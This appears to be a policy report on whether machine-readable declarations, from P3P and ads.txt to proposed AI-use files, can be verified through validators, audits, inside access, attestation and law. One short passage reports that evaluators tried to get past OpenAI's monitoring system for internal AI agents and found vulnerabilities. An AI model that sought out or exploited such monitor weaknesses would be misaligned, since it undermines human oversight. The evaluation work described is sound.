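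The incentives here are much better than P3P's. A newspaper loses sales if it leaves out a genuine seller, and loses income to any fraudster it lists. Buyers have a reason to check the file because they would otherwise pay for counterfeit space. No other scheme discussed here gives both the publisher and the reader a financial reason to want an accurate file.

The evidence that it worked is limited. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications* reports that earlier research on the three records together found relatively low adoption and serious misrepresentation, and concludes that the records cannot prevent this kind of fraud without enforcement. It describes sites that evaded the checks by pooling, in which unrelated websites sell through one shared account. The buyer finds an approved account on the list, but the advertisement may appear on a different site that the buyer would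 have avoided.

*Establishing Trust in Online Advertising with Signed Transactions* (2020) adds that buyers have to trust an authorised seller blindly. The seller may have obtained the space from someone unauthorised, or may offer the same space to several buyers at once. The IAB later proposed `ads.cert`, a standard under which publishers cryptographically sign each offer. It is uncertain how much fraud `ads.txt` prevented, because buyers can count the offers they refuse but not the counterfeits that get through. Fraudsters who could no longer spoof a domain could also turn to pooling.

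A seller missing from an `ads.txt` file can lose a sale immediately, so *terms.txt* is too harsh in grouping `ads.txt` with other files as "declarations with nothing behind them". The file does nothing, however, unless buyers consult it.

### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | Who declares | Who can check | Cost of a false or ignored declaration | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3P compact policies | Websites | The browser, for a few token combinations only | None in practice | Form errors in 34% of 33,139 policies |
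| App privacy labels | App developers | The stores and researchers, by recording traffic | Action by the store, if it learns of the error | Discrepancies in 8% to 81% of apps |
| Do Not Track | Web users, through browsers | Almost nobody | None | The phrase appeared in 8% of sites' privacy policies |
| `robots.txt` | Website owners | The owner, if the crawler gives its real name | Complaints and blocking | Four of seven AI crawlers fully obeyed a ban |
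| `ads.txt` | Publishers | Buyers, before each bid | Lost sales | Low adoption and misrepresentation across three related records |

Some later declarations had problems similar to P3P's. Declarations did better where their readers could easily compare them with information they already saw, and had a reason to do so. Site owners study their server records because crawlers cost them money, and buyers look up sellers because they lose money on counterfeits. App stores can check labels but seem to have less reason to. Strict checks would force them to challenge a large share of the apps they sell, and customers who never discover a false label will not complain about it. Microsoft was in a similar position with its cookie filter.

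Ignored requests and false statements are different kinds of failure, so their percentages do not belong on one scale. If a crawler ignores a newspaper's ban, the newspaper still knows what it asked for and may see the breach, whereas a customer who reads a false label is left believing something untrue. The P3P and label figures are not comparable either, because the large P3P studies tested form and consistency, while the label studies tested behaviour. The figures therefore cannot show whether app labels are more accurate than P3P policies were.

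`ads.txt` has the best incentives in the table, but it is the least like a declaration about AI. A newspaper authorizes a seller by listing it, so publishing the entry makes it true. A bank's published claim that its staff review loan refusals is true only if they actually do the reviews.

Of the later schemes, only app labels have publishers describe their own conduct, as the bank does. Researchers can check an app by monitoring the data it sends from a device they hold. The bank's customers would have no similar way to check its reviews, which take place inside the bank, if they happen at all.

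## How could AI declarations be checked?

A bank's customers cannot watch its staff review loan refusals, but other people can test parts of the bank's claim that they do. Some checks need only the published file and a program to read it, and cost almost nothing. Others require weeks of work by evaluators inside the company, or special hardware in its servers. Stronger methods test more of what a publisher declares, but all leave some room for cheating.

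### Validating the format

A validator can check a file's format in a fraction of a second. If Internet Explorer had run the tests Leon and colleagues used, it would have rejected a third of the compact policies they collected, including `AMZN` and Microsoft's `CAO PSA OUR`.

Many doubtful declarations would still have passed a validator. Leon and colleagues looked up the ten most common P3P strings on a site that compiled statistics about web servers. Six of the ten, including the O'Reilly string, had none of the errors they tested for, and those six appeared on 8,576 sites, about a quarter of the sample. A validator that stored every file it checked could at least flag such strings, because thousands of unrelated organisations are unlikely to handle data in exactly the same way. Some duplicates would have an innocent explanation, such as one company running hundreds of sites.

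Publishers can also keep changing a file until it passes. This would be riskier if AI formats required numbers. Suppose a bank declares that a member of staff reads every refused application, and the format also requires the number of applications it refused last year and the number of reviewers it employed. If the bank reports 90,000 refusals and two reviewers, each reviewer handled about 200 refusals every working day, or one every two and a quarter minutes. A program can calculate this and flag the file. The bank could inflate the number of reviewers, but that would be a definite lie that anyone in the lending team could recognise.

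### Comparing the file with the written policy

Language models now routinely evaluate plain-language policies, which Leon and colleagues wrote in 2010 was "not a task that can be automated". Xie, Ramakrishnan and Li (2025), in *Evaluating Privacy Policies under Modern Privacy Laws At Scale*, tested Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download, on 34 kinds of clause that European and American state privacy laws require in privacy policies. For each kind, the model had to determine which passages contained the clause. People had already labelled the passages, and for nearly every clause, half of them contained it.

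The researchers scored the model with F1, which combines the share of its finds that were correct with the share of real cases it found. A perfect score is 1. The model averaged 0.94 across all the tasks and scored at least 0.84 on each, while earlier methods averaged 0.74 on the tasks where a comparison was possible. One of the 34 clauses, the disclosure of automated decision-making that EU law requires, is close to an AI declaration. The model scored 0.94 on that clause, but the test had only 100 passages. The model did worse on some finer distinctions, scoring 0.54 at recognising when a company shared data with others for personalisation.

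These scores are good enough for screening but not for accusing anyone. Suppose a large purchaser has declarations from 1,000 suppliers, 50 of which conflict with the supplier's written policy, and uses a model that correctly judges 94% of the declarations that conflict and 94% of those that don't. The model will flag 47 of the 50 conflicts and 57 of the other 950 declarations. More than half of the flags will be false alarms, so a person has to check each one, but that means reading 104 policies instead of 1,000.

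The Llama study did not compare policies with coded files. That comparison would add errors of its own, because the two rarely define their terms alike. Still, a language model would almost certainly have caught Wachovia, whose written policy stated that it had no P3P policy. It would also catch a company that declares `oversight: mandatory` but admits in its terms of service that it makes some decisions automatically. It cannot catch a company that tells the same lie in both places. Publishers can also use language models to make the two versions agree, and a lawyer can write the prose so loosely that no declaration contradicts it.

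Scores like these strengthen the objection that companies no longer need to publish coded files. In *Assessing Privacy Policies with AI*, Aydin, Diebel-Fischer and colleagues (2024) point out that automated reading works without companies' cooperation, whereas P3P depended on websites choosing to take part. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o Amazon's privacy notice and a short instruction, and it returned a review with ratings for seven topics and an overall score of 3.5 out of 5. If Amazon had also published a coded version of the notice, it would have had to keep both versions accurate.

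This objection is largely right about finding out what a policy says. But Aydin and colleagues also found it hard to establish whether such reviews are correct, and noted that small changes to the prompt can change the result a good deal. They doubted whether a person who had read only the model's review could give valid consent under EU law, and asked how the law should treat harm caused by a faulty review. A coded declaration avoids part of this problem because the publisher chooses the answer itself, so it cannot blame the reader's software if the answer is wrong.

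A model also cannot extract a statement that a company never made, so coded files remain useful for questions that companies avoid in prose, as P3P files were for data retention. For other questions, they are mainly useful to a checker because they can be compared with the prose to find contradictions.

### Measuring conduct from outside

The app-label studies compared declarations with what apps did on a phone. The privacy researcher Timothy Libert had earlier done something similar for websites, on a much larger scale. In *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection*, he measured the data flows on a million sites and audited the privacy policies of more than 200,000 of them. His software worked in four steps:

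1. It loaded a page and recorded every request that the page sent to another company's domain.
2. It looked up who owned the domain. The address convertro.com, for example, belonged to Convertro, which belonged to Aol, which belonged to Oath, which belonged to Verizon.
3. It found the site's privacy policy and extracted the text, leaving out page footers, where a link to Facebook might look like a disclosure.
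4. It searched the text for the owner's name or the name of any parent company.

This was a generous test, because a policy that mentioned only Verizon got credit for disclosing Convertro. Even so, the sites disclosed fewer than 15% of the data flows that Libert could trace to a named company. When the recipient offered no consumer services, they disclosed it less than 1% of the time. Many of the other policies were vague rather than false. Libert did not count a statement that a site shares data with "third parties" as disclosure, since a reader cannot look up the practices of an unnamed company.

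Once the tool existed, auditing another site took little extra work, and one powerful computer could load 64 pages at a time. But the database of domain owners took years of detective work to build. Companies can also evade this kind of audit by passing data on from their own servers instead of through the visitor's browser, because outsiders can't see those transfers.

The same limit applies to AI, because most AI systems run on a company's own servers or a supplier's. Some uses still leave traces:

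| Declaration | Possible outside trace | How a publisher could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| "Staff answer all customer messages" | Code from a chatbot supplier in the page, or long replies within a second | Run the chatbot from its own servers and delay the replies |
| "A person reviews every loan refusal" | Refusals that arrive seconds after the application | Hold the letters back for a day |
| "Our system does not consider where applicants were born" | Different results for paired test applications that differ only in that detail | Spot the test applications and treat them differently |
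| "Our crawler obeys `robots.txt`" | Site owners' server records | Crawl under another name |
| "People write all our articles" | Invented sources, or stray chatbot phrases in the text | Edit more carefully |

Most of these traces can disprove a declaration but cannot confirm it. A refusal that arrives four seconds after an application, at three in the morning, is very strong evidence that nobody read the application, but a refusal that arrives two days later isn't evidence either way. Individual applicants see only their own letters, so a journalist or consumer group would have to collect a few hundred, with their timing, to find a pattern. Paired applications are the best test in the table because they measure the decisions themselves, but a tester may need hundreds of pairs to detect a modest difference, and false loan applications can be illegal.

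### Certification

A publisher can also pay an independent body to check it and then display that body's seal. TRUSTe sold the best-known privacy seal of the P3P period, and its record is poor. Leon and colleagues found compact policies on 391 of the 3,417 sites it had certified. Of these, 134 (34%) were faulty, the same rate as in their whole sample. Certified sites were also slightly less likely than others to have the required full policy (17% against 21%). Facebook displayed a TRUSTe seal while its compact policy consisted of `DSP LAW`.

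The researchers concluded that TRUSTe was not reviewing compact policies when it issued seals, though it may not have considered them part of its job. But other evidence suggests that the seal was a bad guide to conduct in general. The economist Benjamin Edelman checked certified sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. About 5.4% of TRUSTe's sites were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites overall.

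Edelman's explanation was adverse selection. Sites that visitors would otherwise distrust gain the most from a seal, so they are more eager to apply, and a lenient certifier approves them. In Spence's terms, the seal was a weak signal because dishonest sites could get it almost as easily as honest ones. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, which had stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average in Edelman's data. But BBBOnline sites also had the high rate of P3P format errors that Reay found in 2005, so a seal may be evidence of one kind of conduct and not of another.

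In 2014 the FTC charged TRUSTe with deceiving consumers by telling them that it rechecked certified sites every year. According to the FTC, it had failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled and paid $200,000. Its public declaration about its own conduct was thus false, and it took a regulator with access to its records to establish this.

Certification of AI practices has started in a similar commercial setting. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and independent auditors certify organisations against it. Such an audit can provide good evidence that a bank has a rule requiring human review and has trained its staff to follow it, but much weaker evidence that a person reads every refusal.

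The applicant usually chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing business to a lenient one. A certifier could reduce the problem by doing surprise rechecks of randomly chosen sites and publishing the names of applicants it had rejected, so that readers would at least know some fail.

### Access to the company's own records

In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a risk report that covered its own use of AI. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast. Outsiders had no way to check this, though Anthropic allowed METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, to look inside the company.

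According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI usage. The work took roughly 28 person-weeks.

They also read a private version of the risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

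In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public statement was true on the company's central estimate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was misleading because readers could not tell a figure of 1.97 from one of 1.3. A coded file with a yes-or-no field for "twice as fast" would have hidden the same difference, and no validator or language model could have detected it. This is the clearest case so far of inside access leading to the correction of a company's statement about its own use of AI.

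The public had to take much of the correction on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR listed the types of missing material in a table. They included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

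Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz would have liked fewer of them, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) he accepted them as necessary to get the report. He also thought Congress should ask to see the full version.

Readers of a redacted assessment are trusting the evaluator instead of the company. They have good reasons to trust METR here. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, kept control of its conclusions, could disclose whether redactions mattered, and published a finding less flattering than Anthropic's own. However, one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could lose it future access. Partway through,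 Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models. An evaluator would need that check to test a declaration about how much a company spends on safety.

The terms of access matter as much as the amount. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews, the published ones will tend to be favourable, and readers cannot know how many went unpublished.

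A careful reading is enough to show that some claims are poorly supported. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

Evaluators with access can also test whether a declared safeguard works. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to get past the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has since patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. An inspection is evidence about the period it covered, and a declaration may stay on the website unchanged after that period ends.

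Checking the bank's claim through inside access would take much less work, because the claim is narrow. An inspector could pick 200 of last year's refusals at random and ask who read each one, when, and what they wrote. If all 200 had a proper review, the inspector can be about 95% confident that the bank skipped fewer than 1.5% of its reviews (the rule of thumb is three divided by the sample size). The check might take a few days. A dishonest bank would fill in missing records before the visit, so the inspector should choose the sample without notice and compare the records with something harder to rewrite, such as staff login times.

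### Attestation

The last method uses cryptography instead of an inspector. An attestation is a statement, signed by hardware or an independent party, that something is true of a system. The simplest kind is a signed record of what an AI system did. The blog post *verifiable ai inference* (2026) describes a certificate that lists the model, its version, the time, and short codes computed from the input and the output. Anyone can later confirm that the record hasn't been altered. As with a signed policy file, the signature shows who vouches for the contents but doesn't prove they are true.

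Customers have a practical reason to want more than that. Someone who pays for an expensive model over the internet cannot easily tell whether the provider quietly substituted a cheaper one. Researchers have developed several stronger checks:

| Method | What it can show | Whom the reader has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | The signer vouches for this output | The signer | Very little |
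| Fingerprint of the model's internal calculations | Whether the provider changed the model, the prompt or the numerical precision | Whoever runs the same model to check | A copy of the model and computing time |
| Secure hardware | A particular program ran on the data | The chip maker, and whoever can physically reach the machine | Suitable chips and compatible software |
| Cryptographic proof of the calculation | This exact model produced this output | Nobody, if the mathematics and software are sound | Very heavy computation |

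*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a fingerprint of the second kind. The checker needs a copy of the model, which is easy to get if anyone can download it but not if a company keeps it secret. Cryptographic proofs don't require the checker to have the model. However, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that existing proof systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, which is too slow for a chatbot. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems has proposed a compromise, CommitLLM, in which the provider runs the model as usual but commits to records that a client can audit afterwards. Its researchers designed it for downloadable models because they consider statistical fingerprints too easy to fool and full proofs too computationally demanding.

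Secure hardware is the most practical option for secret models. When the chip loads a program, it computes a code from the program and signs the code with a key the manufacturer built in. A customer can then check whether the code matches the program the company claims to run. The weakness is that the company making the declaration usually owns or rents the machine. In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract such keys from modern Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing under $1,000.

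All of these methods cover only what passes through the attested system, so they are good at establishing that something happened but usually bad at establishing that something did not. The bank could prove that a particular model scored an application at 2:03 p.m. and that the refusal was approved with an employee's key at 2:09. Even a complete and unaltered log could not prove that the employee read the application, or that no other model had sorted the applications beforehand.

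### One claim through every method

Many businesses want to know whether a supplier of AI software trains on their data. For example, a company might sell clinics a system for summarising doctors' notes and publish a file containing the line `trains-on-customer-data: no`.

The line is too vague to check. "Train" might not include small adjustments to an existing model. "Customer data" might exclude notes with the patients' names removed, or the corrections that doctors make to the summaries. The line also does not cover the conduct of any larger AI company from which the vendor may rent its model. A testable version would state that neither the vendor nor any of its suppliers uses the notes, or anything derived from them, to build or adjust any model.

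A validator accepts `no` whether or not it is true. Validation becomes slightly useful if the format also requires a list of suppliers, because a small company that sells a powerful language model but lists no suppliers is worth questioning.

Comparing the declaration with the vendor's written policy is more promising. A language model might find a sentence in the terms that lets the vendor use "de-identified content" to improve its services, which would contradict the testable version of the claim. This check takes minutes and would probably catch most vendors whose web team filled in the file without asking anyone. It would not catch a vendor that lies deliberately, because that vendor will have changed its terms to match the file.

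A clinic can see that its notes go to the vendor, but not what the vendor does with them. To test whether the vendor trains on them, the clinic could invent a drug, describe its supposed effects in fifty fictitious notes, and months later ask the vendor's newest model what the drug does. A correct answer would nearly prove that the vendor had trained on the notes, provided the invented drug had not leaked some other way and the system could not look up the clinic's files.

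A model's failure to reveal the drug is much weaker evidence, because a model can train on a text without being able to repeat it. Suppose the clinic initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true, and a model trained on the notes would reveal the drug one time in five. If the model doesn't reveal it, the clinic's confidence in the claim should rise only to 56%.

A certifier would visit the vendor and examine its rules, its contracts with suppliers and the permissions that stop the training team from reading the clinics' notes. The audit would expose a vendor with no such controls. But the vendor helps decide what the audit covers, and could leave out a research subsidiary that does the training.

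An evaluator with fuller access could ask for a list of every model the vendor had trained and the data used for each. Training takes a lot of computing power, so the evaluator could compare the list with the vendor's computing bills and ask about any large amount that the listed models didn't account for. Anthropic, for example, gave METR data on the computing power used in each area of training. Small adjustments to an existing model might use too little computing power to stand out, and the list might not reveal that somebody had copied the notes into a dataset with a different name.

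A signed record of a training run could establish that a certain model was trained on certain datasets and no others. It would not cover the vendor's next model or any model the vendor kept private.

One way to prove that the vendor does not train on the notes is to ensure that nobody can read them outside a sealed system. The clinic's software would encrypt each note so that only secure hardware running a published program could decrypt it, and that program would return the summary and delete the note. The vendor could not train on the notes because it would never have them in readable form. Apple built its Private Cloud Compute service, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, on this principle. The phone sends data only to servers it has verified are running software that Apple has published for inspection.

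This system has serious drawbacks for an ordinary vendor. The vendor's engineers could not look at a bad summary to diagnose it, and the vendor could not keep a history for doctors to search unless the clinics held the keys. An independent reviewer would have to read the program to confirm that it deletes the notes, and physical attacks on secure chips would remain a worry. Few clinics will be offered such a system. With most vendors, the best evidence a clinic can get is an inspector's account of past training runs, and the vendor could start training on the clinic's notes the week after the inspector leaves.

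## Can legal liability keep AI declarations truthful?

The clinic's software vendor would be less likely to start training on the clinic's notes after the inspector left if a false declaration could bring a large fine. P3P's developers left enforcement largely to the law, but the standard did not address the legal standing of P3P policies, as Cranor noted in her 2004 slides.

### Whether a coded policy was binding

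Many lawyers and officials thought a policy written in P3P code legally bound its publisher. David Medine, a former FTC lawyer, told BNA in October 2001 that there was a good chance the FTC could act against a company that misrepresented its practices in P3P. According to Leon and colleagues, regulators from several countries agreed at a 2002 W3C workshop that such a policy was legally binding, as a statement that consumers could reasonably trust. Cranor and colleagues also considered the coded policy legally equivalent to the prose one, and warned that the FTC might treat a mismatch between them as deceptive.

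In June 2002 BITS, a technology group for large American financial companies, wrote to W3C that it understood only the human-readable policy to be "legally controlling", and asked W3C to agree. On that reading, a bank could publish a favourable P3P code, let browsers act on it, and rely on a less favourable written policy if anyone complained. Weitzner (2002), in a reply that Cranor also signed, refused because people would make decisions based on the code. But he added that W3C was not a legislature or a regulator and could not rule on the law. His colleague Wenning had written in March that the legal value of a P3P statement depended on the jurisdiction.

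The FTC seemed to have the powers it needed. Under its policy statement on deception, the FTC asks whether a statement is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and whether it is "material", meaning likely to affect what they do. The FTC does not have to show that anyone suffered actual injury (Fair, 2019). A false compact policy fits these tests fairly well, since it determined whether a person's browser accepted a cookie. But no consumer ever read one, so the FTC would have had to argue that a company misleads a person when it misleads software acting for them. No court had settled this question.

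In 2010, Leon and colleagues found no FTC action over a machine-readable privacy policy, and in June 2012 Cranor reported that no regulator had publicly taken one. No later case has come to light.

In August 2012 the FTC punished Google over cookies. It charged that Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not place tracking cookies or show them targeted advertisements, and had then done so. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting liability. The case rested on these plain-English assurances, although Google was also sending Internet Explorer its sentence about not having a P3P policy. Halm and Scott describe the case as the FTC's first attempt to punish a company for allegedly breaking an industry's own code of practice. A company that says it follows a voluntary code can therefore face FTC action for breaking that code.

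Lack of proof may have been part of the difficulty with P3P. W3C's *XML signed policy specification* (2003), a proposal for later versions of the standard, warned that a company could too easily repudiate its policy, because nobody could show what had been on its server on a given day. It proposed that companies sign their policies. Lack of proof cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Leon and colleagues named the best-known offenders in 2010. An AI usage file would raise the same problem, and a dated public archive of such files would be a cheap way to solve it.

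### Del Vecchio v. Amazon

Private plaintiffs came closest to testing whether a false code was unlawful. In March 2011, a group of internet users filed a proposed class action against Amazon in federal court in Seattle, alleging that it had used a "gibberish" compact policy to get past Internet Explorer's filter. They also objected to Amazon's use of Flash cookies, which browsers' cookie settings did not then control.

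The plaintiffs relied on four laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a federal law against hacking that requires plaintiffs to show a loss of at least $5,000. Washington's Consumer Protection Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. Trespass to chattels covers interference with someone's belongings, in this case the plaintiffs' computers, and unjust enrichment covers profits that a company has no right to keep.

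Judge Robert Lasnick dismissed every claim on 1 December 2011 but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. *The Cookie Crumbles for Amazon Privacy Plaintiffs*, a commentary on the ruling by the lawyer Balasubramani, explains that the judge found only speculative harm. The plaintiffs argued that Amazon had reduced the value of their personal information, but they had not shown that they had lost any chance to sell it. None had noticed a slower computer. One plaintiff had received junk mail from pet companies after buying pet supplies through Amazon, but the judge thought this too speculative as well. He also found that Amazon's terms and privacy notice disclosed the tracking.

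After the plaintiffs revised their complaint, the judge dismissed the computer-fraud claim for good on 1 June 2012. The plaintiffs had pointed out that their data was worth a great deal to Amazon, but he held that they needed to have lost something themselves and wrote, in a passage Ryoo quotes, that their "raw information is not valuable". They also tried to count the price of anti-virus software towards the $5,000, but Balasubramani points out in *Plaintiffs Squeak Past Motion to Dismiss in Amazon P3P Case* that they had bought it before they visited Amazon's site.

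The consumer-protection and unjust-enrichment claims narrowly survived. Washington law did not require the plaintiffs to prove monetary damages, and the judge could not decide from the complaint alone whether they had agreed to the tracking. He allowed a limited exchange of evidence about Amazon's terms, where they appeared on the site, and how each plaintiff had used the site. He made clear that he expected the terms to defeat both claims. The parties settled before he ruled, and he closed the case on 15 November 2012. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that the settlement was confidential and covered only the individual plaintiff.

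The judge paid little attention to the false code. This surprised Balasubramani, who had expected him to consider whether tricking a browser amounts to misleading its user, or whether a compact policy contains a promise at all. The judge did not need to answer either question, because a private plaintiff generally has to show a loss, and a person whose browser accepts an unwanted cookie rarely loses anything a court can measure.

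If Amazon had disclosed its tracking in the written policy, it was hard to argue that it had deceived people. In effect, the judge came close to the rule the banks had asked for in 2002, but never ruled on it. This is a poor result for anyone who relies on software, since P3P was designed so that people would not have to read the written policy. Balasubramani thought that policy was less helpful to Amazon than the judge believed. It told users that they could control Flash cookies by changing their settings, which is hard to reconcile with evading a browser's settings.

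In 2012, plaintiffs also sued Facebook and Google over their similar strings. In 2015, a federal appeals court revived part of the litigation over Google's cookies, stressing that Google had publicly presented itself as respecting browsers' cookie blocking. Once again, the plain-language statement, rather than the string, gave the plaintiffs a case.

A lawsuit over an AI usage file could fail in the same way. Suppose a lender's file contains `oversight: mandatory`, but its terms of service disclose that software makes some decisions alone. If an applicant sued over the file, the lender would argue that it had disclosed the truth in its terms. Mitschke's format includes a link to the written policy, which the lender could cite in its defence.

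### A signal that California law makes binding

Regulators in California can enforce Global Privacy Control (GPC) without having to prove deception. GPC is a short signal that a browser sends with each request, asking the site not to sell or share the user's personal information. It is technically almost the same as Do Not Track, but the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives people a right to opt out of such sales, and the state's regulations require businesses to treat the signal as a valid use of that right.

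The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a draft revision of the rules, shows how much detail this takes:

- The signal must be in a format that businesses commonly recognise, and whoever supplies it must make clear to users that it opts them out.
- A business that sells or shares personal information must apply the opt-out to the browser or device and to any profile linked to it, including one under a pseudonym. If it knows who the user is, it must opt that person out too.
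- It may not demand further information before it complies.
- If the signal conflicts with a setting the user chose earlier on that site, the signal prevails, although the business may tell the user about the conflict.

The requirement to make the effect clear addresses the objection that advertisers raised to Internet Explorer's default Do Not Track setting. The agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy (2026), opened a formal comment period on the revision on 4 December. A 2025 California law will also require browsers to offer this kind of signal from January 2027.

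Two bodies enforce these rules, the state's Attorney General and CalPrivacy. These are the clearest cases in which ignoring the signal was part of the charge:

| Company | When | Amount | What else was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | It did not disclose that it sold customers' data, and did not fix the problems within 30 days |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Its other opt-out methods did not work properly |
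| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | It allegedly went on selling and sharing data after people opted out |
| Polaris | Reported in November 2026 | $910,986 | Its "Decline All" button set off a tracker belonging to Meta |

The Attorney General's early settlements were mainly about whether a company offered an opt-out at all, and the later ones were about whether it worked across all the company's systems, according to a law firm's table of the cases (Lowenstein 2026). The Disney case grew out of a 2024 investigation of streaming services (Cooley 2026), and Nahra describes the settlement as the largest under the act at the time. A joint investigation of Polaris also produced Minnesota's first case under its own privacy law, according to *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre 2026).

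Regulators have also penalised other failures under the same act. On 10 November 2026, CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) announced a fine of nearly $3 million, a larger sum than Disney's. Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking* reports that the agency accused FedEx of sharing visitors' information with advertisers without telling the visitors or letting them opt out. A week later Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).

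These cases are easier to bring than a case over a false P3P policy. The regulator only has to show that the business received the signal and ignored it, and does not need to find a victim who lost money or decide whether anyone can deceive a browser. An investigator can often get this evidence by switching the signal on, loading a page and recording which trackers run, so regulators can check many companies at once. The California Department of Justice says the Sephora case came from a sweep of this kind, and IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date* describes another that California and other states ran together in 2025.

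The fines do not show how many businesses obey the signal. Four years after the Sephora case, regulators were still finding large companies that ignored it. Outside tests also miss any data that a company passes on from its own servers.

The GPC technical specification lets a site publish a file declaring that it honours the signal. California's regulators can ignore this file, because a company that sells the data after receiving the signal breaks the law whether or not it promised not to. The AI equivalent would be a law requiring lenders to have a person review refusals, which would make the bank's declaration much less important. No such general duty exists for most uses of AI, so for most companies the law can only punish a false claim.

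### Laws for the largest AI developers

The newest AI laws have rules against false statements, but the rules cover very few companies. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit the risk of a catastrophe. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and why.

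No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such a statement about their compliance with their own frameworks. A developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

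SB 53 therefore answers the question P3P's lawyers left open, because a developer violates it by making a false statement, and nobody has to show an injury. But each developer writes its own framework, and one that promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" is very hard to violate. The law is therefore stricter on companies that make specific commitments.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to bring the two closer, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed set those limits at $10 million and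 $30 million.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these duties or for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. It is less clear what a supplier risks by making a false claim on its website about something the Act does not require it to publish.

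A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission endorsed in August 2025, fills in some of the detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office. They publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the copyright chapter promise to obey `robots.txt` and other widely recognised formats in which site owners reserve their rights. This promise resembles California's treatment of GPC but is weaker, because a company can decline to sign and show in another way that it complies with the Act.

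### What reaches an ordinary company's file

A bank, hospital or newspaper that published an AI usage file would be subject to the general law on misleading claims, but not to these frontier rules. Regulators already apply that law to claims about AI. In 2025 the FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer. The company paid $193,000. The FTC also acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In tests on general text, the tool was right 53% of the time.

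Both cases were about how well a product worked, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has punished companies for false accounts of their own use of AI. In 2024 the investment adviser Delphia paid $225,000 because it had falsely claimed to feed clients' data into its AI models. In 2025 the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had told investors that the system removed the need for people to take orders, but people had to step in on the great majority of them. Presto concealed human work, but a bank that claimed human work that never happened would be making much the same kind of false statement.

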